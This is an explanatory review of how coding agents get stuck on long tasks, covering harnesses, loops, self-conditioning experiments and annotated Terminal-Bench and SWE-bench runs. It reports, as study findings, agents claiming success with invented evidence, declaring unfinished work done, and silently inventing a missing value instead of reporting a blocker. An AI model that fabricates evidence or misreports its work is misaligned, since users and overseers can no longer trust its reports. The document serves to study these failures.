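# Where coding agents fail on long tasks: loops, dead ends and the role of human direction

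## What a coding agent does and what it means to be stuck

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, running it and reading the result. It might search the files, edit one or run the tests. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Unlike a chatbot, which returns code as text and stops, a coding agent may work on a bug report for minutes or days, and each step depends on what earlier steps did to the files.

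Long runs can fail in a way that single answers cannot, because the agent can keep working without making progress. This section first describes what a run consists of, then explains exactly what it means to be stuck.

### The cycle and the harness

In each step, the model writes some reasoning and names an action. A program outside the model carries out the action and adds the output to the record that the model reads next. This cycle continues until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a budget (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Do Not Stop*).

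The program around the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines. Its loop checks the cost and step limits, sends the whole message history to the model, runs the command the model returns, appends the output to the history and repeats. Codex has about 1.1 million lines, and most of the extra code in such large harnesses is for safety, user interfaces and extensions. Harnesses with more elaborate loops did not tend to score higher on benchmarks, although the developers reported these scores themselves, using different models on different dates.

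In most of these harnesses, the run ends when the model sends a reply with no action in it, so the model doing the work also determines when the run ends.

Suppose a scheduling program has a function that turns text such as "1h30m" into minutes, and it returns 60 where it should return 90. An agent might fix it like this:

1. It runs the tests. One fails: expected 90, got 60.
2. It finds the function and prints it. The code returns as soon as it has read the first unit, so the "30m" never counts.
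3. It edits the function to add up all the units.
4. It runs the tests again. The first failure is gone, but a plain "45" with no unit now gives 0 instead of 45.
5. It adds a case for numbers without a unit.
6. It runs the tests a third time, and everything passes.

The model then writes a short summary and the harness ends the run. Step 3 introduced a new fault, which is common, and the tests exposed it one step later, while the cause was still easy to find.

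### When a run outgrows the context window

Each step adds the model's reasoning, the command it runs and often a long output to the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. This window holds up to a million tokens (word fragments) in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, but a long enough run will still fill it.

Mini-SWE-Agent does nothing to shorten its history as it grows. Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied have a model summarise the history once it passes a threshold. Gemini CLI summarises when the history exceeds half of the model's context window, and keeps the most recent 30% word for word. Claude Code waits until the context window is nearly full, replaces the older conversation with a summary and then reloads up to five files.

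Truncation takes less computation than summarising because it only removes text. OpenCode, an open-source harness, can drop old tool outputs while protecting the newest 40,000 tokens. Hermes, another open-source system, comes closer to a fresh start because each time it summarises, it closes the session and opens a new one linked to the old. The full record survives, and the agent can search it. Agents can also leave notes on disk. In OpenHands, the model is instructed to write lasting facts into AGENTS.md, a file that the agent reads in later sessions.

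Any of these methods can lose the record of what an agent has already tried, which an agent in trouble badly needs. A summary of the run above might mention that the function now adds up all units but omit the failure on plain "45". A later rewrite could then bring that failure back. Some designs guard against parts of this problem. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary to preserve the original goals, and OpenCode's summaries have fixed headings for the objective, the state of the work and the next move.

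### Five forms of being stuck

An agent is stuck when it keeps taking steps without getting closer to finishing. The traces below are invented and use the same duration bug as before. The numbers on the left are step numbers.

The plainest form is exact repetition:

```
14  run test_duration  ->  expected 90, got 60
15  run test_duration  ->  expected 90, got 60
16  run test_duration  ->  expected 90, got 60
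```

Nothing changes between these runs, so steps 15 and 16 are wasted. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of repeated actions in agents, defines such a loop as repeating an earlier call with identical arguments and getting the same result. In one of its examples, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, and received the same coordinates each time.

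An agent can also alternate between two states:

```
21  add up all units, run tests     ->  "1h30m" passes, "45" fails
22  restore old version, run tests  ->  "45" passes, "1h30m" fails
23  add up all units, run tests     ->  "1h30m" passes, "45" fails
```

Each step here differs from the one before it and fixes a real failure. The cycle can be longer than two steps. *CANDID* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer's screen, treats any repeating pattern of two to four actions as a possible loop.

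In the next trace the tests need a package called freezegun, and the machine has no internet connection:

```
30  pip install freezegun            ->  no network
31  python -m pip install freezegun  ->  no network
32  pip3 install --user freezegun    ->  no network
```

The three commands differ, but they all try the same strategy, which has already failed. Agents can also repeat themselves in their reasoning. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, labels reasoning "stagnant" when two consecutive passages overlap by more than 75% on a standard measure of shared text. One agent in those tests wrote that it was giving up, failed to do so, and then wrote the same thing again.

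Repeated repair of a wrongly diagnosed fault is harder to see. Say that the failing test checks an invoice, which gets its minutes from the duration function:

```
40  edit billing.py: round up, not down      ->  expected 90, got 60
44  edit billing.py: use decimal numbers     ->  expected 90, got 60
49  edit billing.py: clear the cached total  ->  expected 90, got 60
```

Each edit is new and fairly sensible, but the agent keeps assuming that the fault is in the billing code and never opens the file that contains the fault.

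Finally, the agent can diagnose the fault correctly and choose a repair that cannot work:

```
60  replace the function with a library  ->  31 of 40 tests pass
75  convert inputs to its format         ->  36 of 40 tests pass
98  adjust its output                    ->  39 of 40 tests pass
```

Here the library discards seconds, which the last test needs, and the agent cannot recover them from the library's output. This is an unrecognised dead end, and for a long time it looks like success. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a method for limiting what coding agents cost, instructs a model judge to distinguish stuck runs from those making progress, which it identifies by changing failures, a narrowing problem and new hypotheses. The trace above shows at least the first two. Someone who knew the library could have stopped the run at step 60, but someone reading only the log probably could not have. As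 a fallback, the instructions treat a run far past the typical length with recurring failures as a likely dead end, even if it touches many files.

### Useful repetition, and runs that end too soon

Agents also repeat actions when they are not stuck. The agent that fixed the duration bug ran the same test command three times, and the code had changed each time. *DeLoop* therefore does not count a repeated call as a loop if it produces a new result. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) instead compares both the action and the state in which the agent takes it, because a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed.

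The two rules give different results when the agent edits the code, reruns the tests and gets exactly the same failure. This is a repeat under the first rule but not under the second, as long as the second rule's state includes the contents of the files. The second rule seems better for coding, since the agent has learned that its edit did not help. But five such edits in a row may mean that the agent is stuck.

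Other runs fail because the agent ends them too soon. If the agent in the example had quit after step 4 and noted that one test still failed, it would have stopped too early but reported its progress honestly. If it had quit after step 5 and reported that all tests passed, without running them, that would be a false completion, even if the code was right. In Hermes, the harness guards against this by rejecting the final answer and making the run continue when the agent has changed code files but produced no fresh evidence of checking them. A stuck run can also end too soon. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counts giving up separately from repetition, but repetition often appeared to lead the agent to give up.

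Some endless runs come from ordinary programming mistakes in the software around the model. Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 agent projects for cycles of model calls or other costly operations without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. An effective step limit fixes this kind of fault, but when an agent is stuck on a task, the limit only reduces what the failed run costs.

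### The arithmetic of length

Why length matters so much is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *p*, the agent later repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, and any error left unrepaired ruins the task. The chance that a run of *n* steps succeeds is then

(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If each step is 99% reliable, the error probability *p* is 0.01. If every error is fatal, the agent completes 200 steps with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls to 0.001, and the probability of completing all 200 steps rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

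| Steps | No errors repaired | 9 in 10 repaired | 99 in 100 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

In this model, repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. This is why it matters so much whether an agent notices its mistakes, and why being stuck, which is a failure to repair them, does so much harm on long tasks.

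The model holds only if errors are independent and the rates never change, and neither is true in practice. A loop is the extreme case of dependence, because once step 14 has failed, steps 15 and 16 are almost certain to fail in the same way. A wrong diagnosis also makes errors dependent, since one mistake leads to a string of useless edits.

Error rates also differ between tasks, so an average can give a misleading estimate of how many tasks succeed. Suppose half of a set of 200-step tasks have 99.9% reliability per step and the other half have 98.1%. The average is 99%, but 82% of the first half succeed and 2% of the second, or 42% overall. If every task had 99% reliability per step, only 13% would succeed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take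 a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily for longer tasks. This is only indirect evidence, because human minutes are not agent steps, but it fits badly with a fixed risk per unit of work.

The repair rate probably varies the most. In the small bug fix, a test caught the mistake at once, but if no test covers a mistake, the agent may build a hundred later edits on it. Studies of annotated runs have measured how early the damage tends to start. In a dead end, the chance of repair is zero until the agent abandons the approach.

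### How long the tasks are now

At the end of 2026, agents finish long tasks too often for looping to be the usual outcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert, and its best-known measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR updated its figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If such a task took 1,000 steps, a model that succeeded half the time would make only one fatal error in about 1,400 steps.

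Results on everyday work are lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally. Part of the gap presumably arises because benchmarks favour work that a program can check automatically. The 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did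 not complete alone includes every task where an agent fell short or a person stepped in, whatever the reason, and not only those where the agent got stuck in a loop.

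## Experiments on why models repeat themselves and lose track

Long runs are especially likely to fail if one error makes the next more likely. In one form of this, called self-conditioning, a model makes more mistakes once its context contains its own earlier ones. Recorded runs alone cannot establish the effect, because many mistakes in a run may only mean that the task was hard. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which compares 19 coding agents, shows how such records can mislead. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on 416 tasks that only some of the agents solved, the successful runs were 10% longer. Experiments avoid this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing the model's context.

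### Self-conditioning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that needs no planning. Each model had a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

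The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline since turn 1 had to come from length. This decline was smaller in larger models, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and using a larger model did not prevent this. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a history full of errors is another error.

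Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped models without thinking. Asking them to recheck their total each turn gave mixed results because the checks used up context and contained errors of their own.

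Thinking does not seem to solve the problem completely, however. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with thinking on. For the coding test, they chose 50 problems that each model had failed at its first attempt. When five earlier turns showed a wrong solution as the model's own answer, accuracy fell by 36% on average. On geometry problems, it fell by 37%.

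In the running-total task, each turn adds a new word, so a thinking model can ignore its earlier answers and work out the new one afresh. Nam and colleagues instead repeated the same question with a wrong answer already attached, which is closer to a stuck agent's situation. But they gave the model no sign that the answer was wrong, whereas a coding agent usually sees a failing test.

Correct answers can also narrow what a model tries. The same researchers showed models a working but unusual program, presented as their own earlier answer. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written 27 different programs in 50 attempts, but after seeing the example it wrote the same one all 50 times. An agent in a dead end needs to try something different, and this result suggests that seeing its own earlier work makes that less likely.

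### How a failed call leads to the next one

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the first repetition directly in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Take a context *C*, an action *a* that will fail there, and the error message *o* that comes back. The quantity of interest is

*G* = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

A positive *G* means that recording the failure made the model less likely to repeat the action, which is the purpose of recording it. *G* was negative for all six models, so recording the failure made them more likely to repeat it. The average was about −1.03 per token, which made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. A ten-token call would become about 30,000 times as likely, although its starting probability is tiny. When the choice was between the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones,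 the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To separate the call from the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. In these models, then, a loop can start as follows:

1. The model writes a call, and it fails.
2. The harness adds the exact text of the call to the record, with the error message.
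3. The model's tendency to copy makes that text more likely. The error message pushes only weakly, and not always in the right direction.
4. If the model repeats the call, the record holds two copies, and the pull towards a third grows.

Gumaan measured only the first three steps. Nam and colleagues provide evidence for the last by varying the number of planted mistakes. Three open-weight models lost 10–42% of their accuracy after one mistake and 24–62% after five. When Gemma2-9B answered hard science questions incorrectly, it chose the planted answer 70% of the time after two copies of it and 99% after ten.

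Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of Gumaan's effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats. Deletion restored the context that had produced the failure, and because the model always chose its most likely next token, it wrote the same call again.

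This conflicts with *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026), which recommends clearing the context before a retry. Yang fitted a mathematical model to results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and estimated that the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt stays in the context. The main evidence is that agents solved 81.2% of tasks within three attempts, compared with the 98.6% expected if the attempts were independent. But differences in difficulty between tasks could produce this gap even if failed attempts had no effect on later ones. If agents always solved 73% of the tasks and solved the rest 11% of the time, three independent attempts would succeed on 81%.

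*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested fresh context directly, but the results are largely inconclusive because the numbers were so small. Fresh context changed how the runs failed, and successes went from one in 20 attempts to none, but the test could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

### What larger models do with a record of their errors

Within each family that Gumaan tested, the larger model repeated itself less. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models behind today's coding agents.

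Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested much larger models. They stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had just stored a wrong value, edited its history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same state. With a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few targets right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Another edit made the history show the agent storing the right value, although the wrong one was still in place. This lowered the share of correct targets from 50% to 44%.

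These models seem to have used the record to judge what was left to do. If they had mainly copied what they saw, the false record should have helped, since it contained the right value. They may also have given extra weight to the note because it came as a user's message. In a second experiment, on tasks in simulated everyday apps, the researchers edited the message that reports whether a database change worked. A success message cut the completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change had not happened, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

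When a harness shortens a history, a summary that records a repair as done while the files still contain the fault could do more harm than the original, messy record. Agents also create such mismatches when nobody has edited their history. In 1,350 ordinary runs on the first benchmark, agents declared 1,074 finished, but 393 of those still had a wrong value.

Earlier errors can even help an agent once it has recovered from them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents which had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of other types. This comparison is within recorded runs, so part of the gap may exist because some types of error are easier to recover from. The gap is consistent with the result for the truthful note, which also put an error and its correction side by side. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are a generation behind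 GPT-6 Astra, and it is still unknown how far newer models reduce the harm from a false record.

### Loops inside the model's reasoning

A model can also loop before it takes any action, by writing the same reasoning over and over. Whether this happens depends a lot on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely token.

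Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 words, or a similar number of tokens, appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on a larger model's answers, looped in 30%, while its teacher looped in 4%. A perfect student would loop no more than its teacher, so the gap suggests that the smaller model learned imperfectly. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

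To see how imperfect learning leads to loops, the researchers trained small models to find a path through a maze-like graph. In the training examples, the walker moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction there were five ways forward, and the model could not learn which was right. It therefore split the 0.7 between them, at 0.14 each, and going back became the most likely single move. In general, with *n* indistinguishable ways forward and probability *p* of going back, this happens when

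*p* > (1 − *p*) / *n*

At temperature 0, the trained model reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. Something similar may happen when a coding agent has to choose among many new hypotheses but can always rerun the test or restate the problem instead.

Loops also appeared when every way forward was equally good. The model still slightly favoured some of the five paths over others, and on 80% of return visits to the junction its top-ranked path was the same as before. Copying its own past choices cannot fully explain this, because its second-ranked path also tended to stay the same, even though the model never took that path at temperature 0.

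Once a loop has begun, repetition can strengthen it. The researchers made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. The model trained on this data behaved almost normally at first, but its probability of going back rose toward 1 the longer it looped. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. Even a little repetitive text in the training data may be enough to make loops hard to leave.

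Raising the temperature breaks many loops but does not fix the underlying errors. In a version of the hard maze where the training examples also explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would take 25. Training on walks that favoured unvisited paths worked better when all paths were equally good, and eliminated looping at temperature 0. Most providers already recommend higher temperatures for reasoning models, and larger models loop less, so word-for-word loops are probably much rarer in current coding agents than these figures suggest.

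### Coherence debt: when a needed fact is missing

Agents can also go wrong because they lack a fact at the moment they need it. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, call this shortfall coherence debt. For each edit, it is the number of needed facts that are neither in the recent context nor in what the model remembers from training:

*D* = | *needed* \ (*in context* ∪ *remembered*) |

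Suppose renaming a function means changing two other files and a configuration setting. An agent that has read only one of those files has a debt of two, because it does not know about the other file or the setting. If the agent still has such gaps after repeated cycles of reading, editing and testing, it is stuck, and more edits will not fix the problem.

The study covers seven models and five harnesses, but most of its tests used fewer. In one test, models had to update code for four invented libraries. Without the rules and source files, none of 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. With them in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

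Another test used eight groups of files, each with a secret value that four tests depended on. The researchers removed the value from some groups and left the others alone:

| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing value caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. The groups were independent by design, so a missing value in one could not affect the others. In a real project, other code may build on the wrong value.

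When every value was missing, models differed greatly in how often they reported that they were blocked. Claude Opus did so in all eight trials, Claude Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. Within the Claude family, the stronger models reported the problem more often. GPT-5 in Codex never reported it in eight trials, nor did GLM-5.2 in OpenCode in six. Agents that did not report the problem usually went ahead and did the work wrong, and Haiku sometimes created the missing file with an invented value.

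### Does a longer context do harm by itself?

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether the distance between a fact and the edit that uses it matters. They put a needed value in the prompt, followed by irrelevant text and then the instruction. Claude Sonnet, working with tools, solved all 24 trials at every distance up to 128,000 characters. DeepSeek and Qwen, without tools, also solved every trial at distances up to 200,000 characters. In a longer test, an agent read 16 coding rules once and then worked through up to 96 small tasks. It followed every rule throughout all seven trials, even as the context reached about 140,000 tokens.

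*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a contrary result. Its experiments tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence stood immediately before the question, so the distance between them cannot have been the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another contrary result from LONGCODEU, a 2025 test of nine models on understanding long code. Their performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens.

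Differences in design probably explain much of this disagreement. At roughly four characters per token, 128,000 characters is only about 32,000 tokens, the point beyond which LONGCODEU found a decline. The distance test was also very easy, since the model only had to find a value and use it. Every score was 100%, so a modest loss of ability would not show. Mohammadi and colleagues tried a harder version that required arithmetic, but Qwen solved only 8% to 19% at any distance, and scores that low also make a decline hard to detect.

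The 96-task test was much longer, but each finished task may have given the agent a fresh example of code that followed the rules. The harness also never had to drop or summarise anything, which is when a long run would lose a fact.

These results suggest that current models can find a single fact in a moderately long context, but combining many facts may still get harder as the context grows. The kind of added text may matter too. In small trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex together solved five of six tasks when the irrelevant material was in separate documents, but three of twelve when it was inside files they had to edit. A fairer test of length would repeat the same tasks with controlled amounts of added text, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends, and use tasks that models solve about half the time.

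### From isolated tests to software tasks

Some of these effects seem to appear in fuller tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's own earlier responses. Both figures depend on assigning causes after the fact. The three agent benchmarks also cover household tasks, shopping and general questions, not software.

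Coherence debt has proved harder to detect in real repositories. On SWE-bench Verified, Mohammadi and colleagues checked whether agents had read the files connected to the ones they edited, but this measure predicted success no better than chance. This may be because models remember popular repositories from training, or because the links between files that the researchers could measure were not the ones that mattered for each bug.

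The experiments also require little diagnosis. In the running-total task the next operation is always obvious, and the invented libraries come with a list of what to change, so neither can show why an agent settles on a wrong explanation for a bug or what would make it consider another. *Failure as a Process* (2026) attributes 39% of wasted execution in coding runs to repeatedly fixing the wrong cause.

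## Annotated benchmark runs, from first error to final failure

Experiments with planted errors can show that one mistake makes the next more likely, but they can't show at what point real runs go wrong or what agents do afterwards. To learn this, researchers read recorded runs step by step and label them. *Failure as a Process*, from July 2026, is one of the largest such studies. Its runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks such as building a website in a Git repository or setting file permissions. Terminal-Bench scores a run only by whether the machine's final state passes the tests, not by the steps the agent took.

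Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks in three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus 2), producing 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run in full and decided the final labels. Their agreement on the main labels was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but starting from the same draft may have raised it. The researchers left out runs that timed out or crashed. An agent in an endless loop would probably time out, so the worst loops may be missing.

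### Three points in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

- **Decisive error:** the mistake that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the agent's first mistake.
- **Lock-in:** the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery.
- **Visible sign:** the first output showing that something is wrong, such as an error message. Some runs never produce one.

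In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent made the decisive error of taking this as success when it was still in its starting folder, /app. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the command falls back to the current folder without reporting an error.

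The annotators placed lock-in at step 6 because the agent had settled on the wrong folder by then and never checked its location again. It then wrote every page of the site without getting an error message. The first visible sign of the error came at step 23, when the agent tried to add the pages to Git and got a message that the folder was not a repository. That was 21 steps after the error and 17 after lock-in.

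Even at step 23, a person could probably have rescued this run by moving the pages into the right folder. Lock-in means that this run did not recover, and the researchers note that recovery may still have been possible.

Across all failed runs, the medians were:

| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| Visible sign, if any | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

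These figures seem to leave about five steps for recovery. But the median recovery window, measured from decisive error to lock-in within each run, is only one step. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, as three invented runs show:

| | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Run B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Run C | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

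The number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in varied widely. In 39% of failed runs, both happened at the same step, leaving no time to recover. Another 44% left at least three steps, and 239 runs, or one in five, left more than ten. A person or program watching the agent would therefore have had a real chance to step in on a sizeable minority of runs, but only by noticing the error before the agent did.

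### Why the decisive errors happen

The annotators also gave each decisive error one cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable strategy but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
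| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

False premises, forgotten requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature actions add up to 57.9%. In all of these, the agent misused available information. Limits of knowledge or skill account for 32.8%. Misuse of information was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and harness, although its share ranged from 44% to 80%.

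Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in MiniSWE, adopted a false premise while trying to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. Its first command used sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and returned an error saying that sudo did not exist. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran a command to create the folder and, only if that succeeded, use sudo to add a user group. This returned the same error, which meant that the folder had been created. The agent missed this and eventually set up the permissions on a different folder inside /root, the administrator's home directory. It was almost certainly running as administrator all along and had never needed sudo.

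The categories are also blurred. An annotator could reasonably have classified this run as missing knowledge instead of misused information, reasoning that the agent did not know how sudo works.

Agents also fail on SWE-bench bug reports because of false premises. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that made the mathematics library SymPy give a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. Two agents, Prometheus and OpenHands, decided that the problem was how the code handled symbols. Prometheus's change caused recursion errors, so it added more code to handle them. OpenHands wrote patches for a series of increasingly unrelated error messages. Neither reconsidered its diagnosis. A third agent, SWE-agent, suspected the type of division and fixed the bug by adding a simple check.

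An agent can understand a bug and still fix it in the wrong place. *Beyond Resolution Rates* examines 12 tasks that none of its 19 agents solved, even though each needed changes to at most ten lines in one file. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some screens and saves the doubled value, so each time a user saves and reloads the figure, the resolution doubles again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line reference fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display.

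On 10 of the 12 tasks, the best agent misjudged where or how broadly to intervene in this way. The researchers chose these tasks because every agent had failed them, so such errors are probably less common in general.

### Reaching the right code and still failing

Agents usually find the right files before they fail. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that 59% to 81% of failed patches, depending on the agent and the version of SWE-bench, changed every file that the reference fix changed. For successful patches, the figure was 92% to 97%.

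*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs with reference fixes, function by function. In SWE-agent and OpenHands, the five strongest of the seven models tested, including GPT-5, edited at least half of the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. On PolyBench, which adds Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, the same models did so in only 21% to 33% of their failed SWE-agent runs. Finding the right code may therefore be easy mainly in the well-known Python projects that make up SWE-bench.

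The two studies' results for functions also conflict. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, only 21% to 34% of successful patches changed all the functions that the reference fix changed. Kim and colleagues found that when several models solved a task, they changed exactly the same functions 94% of the time. Both results can be true only if successful agents tend to change the same functions as each other but not the same ones as the reference fix, which seems unlikely. The studies' programs for matching edits to functions probably worked differently, so the results for files are more reliable.

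To find out what went wrong after agents reached the right functions, Kim and colleagues sorted 914 such failures in SWE-agent. The largest group, at 39.7%, was what they call coherence collapse, in which the agent abandons or breaks its own earlier progress. It takes two forms:

- **Confused thrashing (29.1%):** the agent edits the right file at least three times, and none of those edits survives in the final patch.
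- **Near-correct corrupted (10.6%):** an earlier edit shares more than half of its text with the reference fix, and a later edit overwrites or damages it.

The evidence for thrashing is weaker because the definition also counts an agent that tries three wrong fixes and rightly removes them. Coherence collapse rose from 22% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 64% in the longest, almost entirely because of thrashing. Longer runs give an agent more chances to make three such edits, so some of this rise comes from the definition.

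The near-correct cases are more convincing. Of 97 such runs, 30 contained an edit that closely matched the reference fix, and in five of those the edit was identical to it. The researchers submitted those five edits separately and all five passed the full tests, so the agents in those runs had solved the task and then undone their own work. The rate of near-correct failures did not change with run length, which suggests that an overfull context window is not the main cause.

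### What agents do after lock-in

An agent that has failed rarely stops at once. *Failure as a Process* sorts failed runs by what took up most of the steps after lock-in, and counts all of those steps as wasted:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
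| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Wrong repairs and repeated approaches make up 39% of failed runs but 68% of wasted steps, because they last the longest. Agents repaired the wrong problem more often than they repeated themselves, and doing so also wasted more steps. A program that detects only repeated actions would miss much of this waste.

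Invented evidence appeared in 26% of failed runs, more than the table suggests, and was the main behaviour in 15%. These figures exclude agents that honestly but wrongly reported success. In 84% of the runs with invented evidence, the invention began at or after lock-in, and the median start was exactly at lock-in. The researchers conclude that agents fabricate because they have failed, which fits the timing. But annotators might also have judged that recovery ended when the agent started inventing results, and that alone would make invention and lock-in coincide.

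### How successful runs differ

*Failure as a Process* found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, or about 433 runs. Another 1,184 runs failed, so agents that made an error went on to succeed about 27% of the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar recovery rate of 30.5%, although the two sets of runs may overlap.

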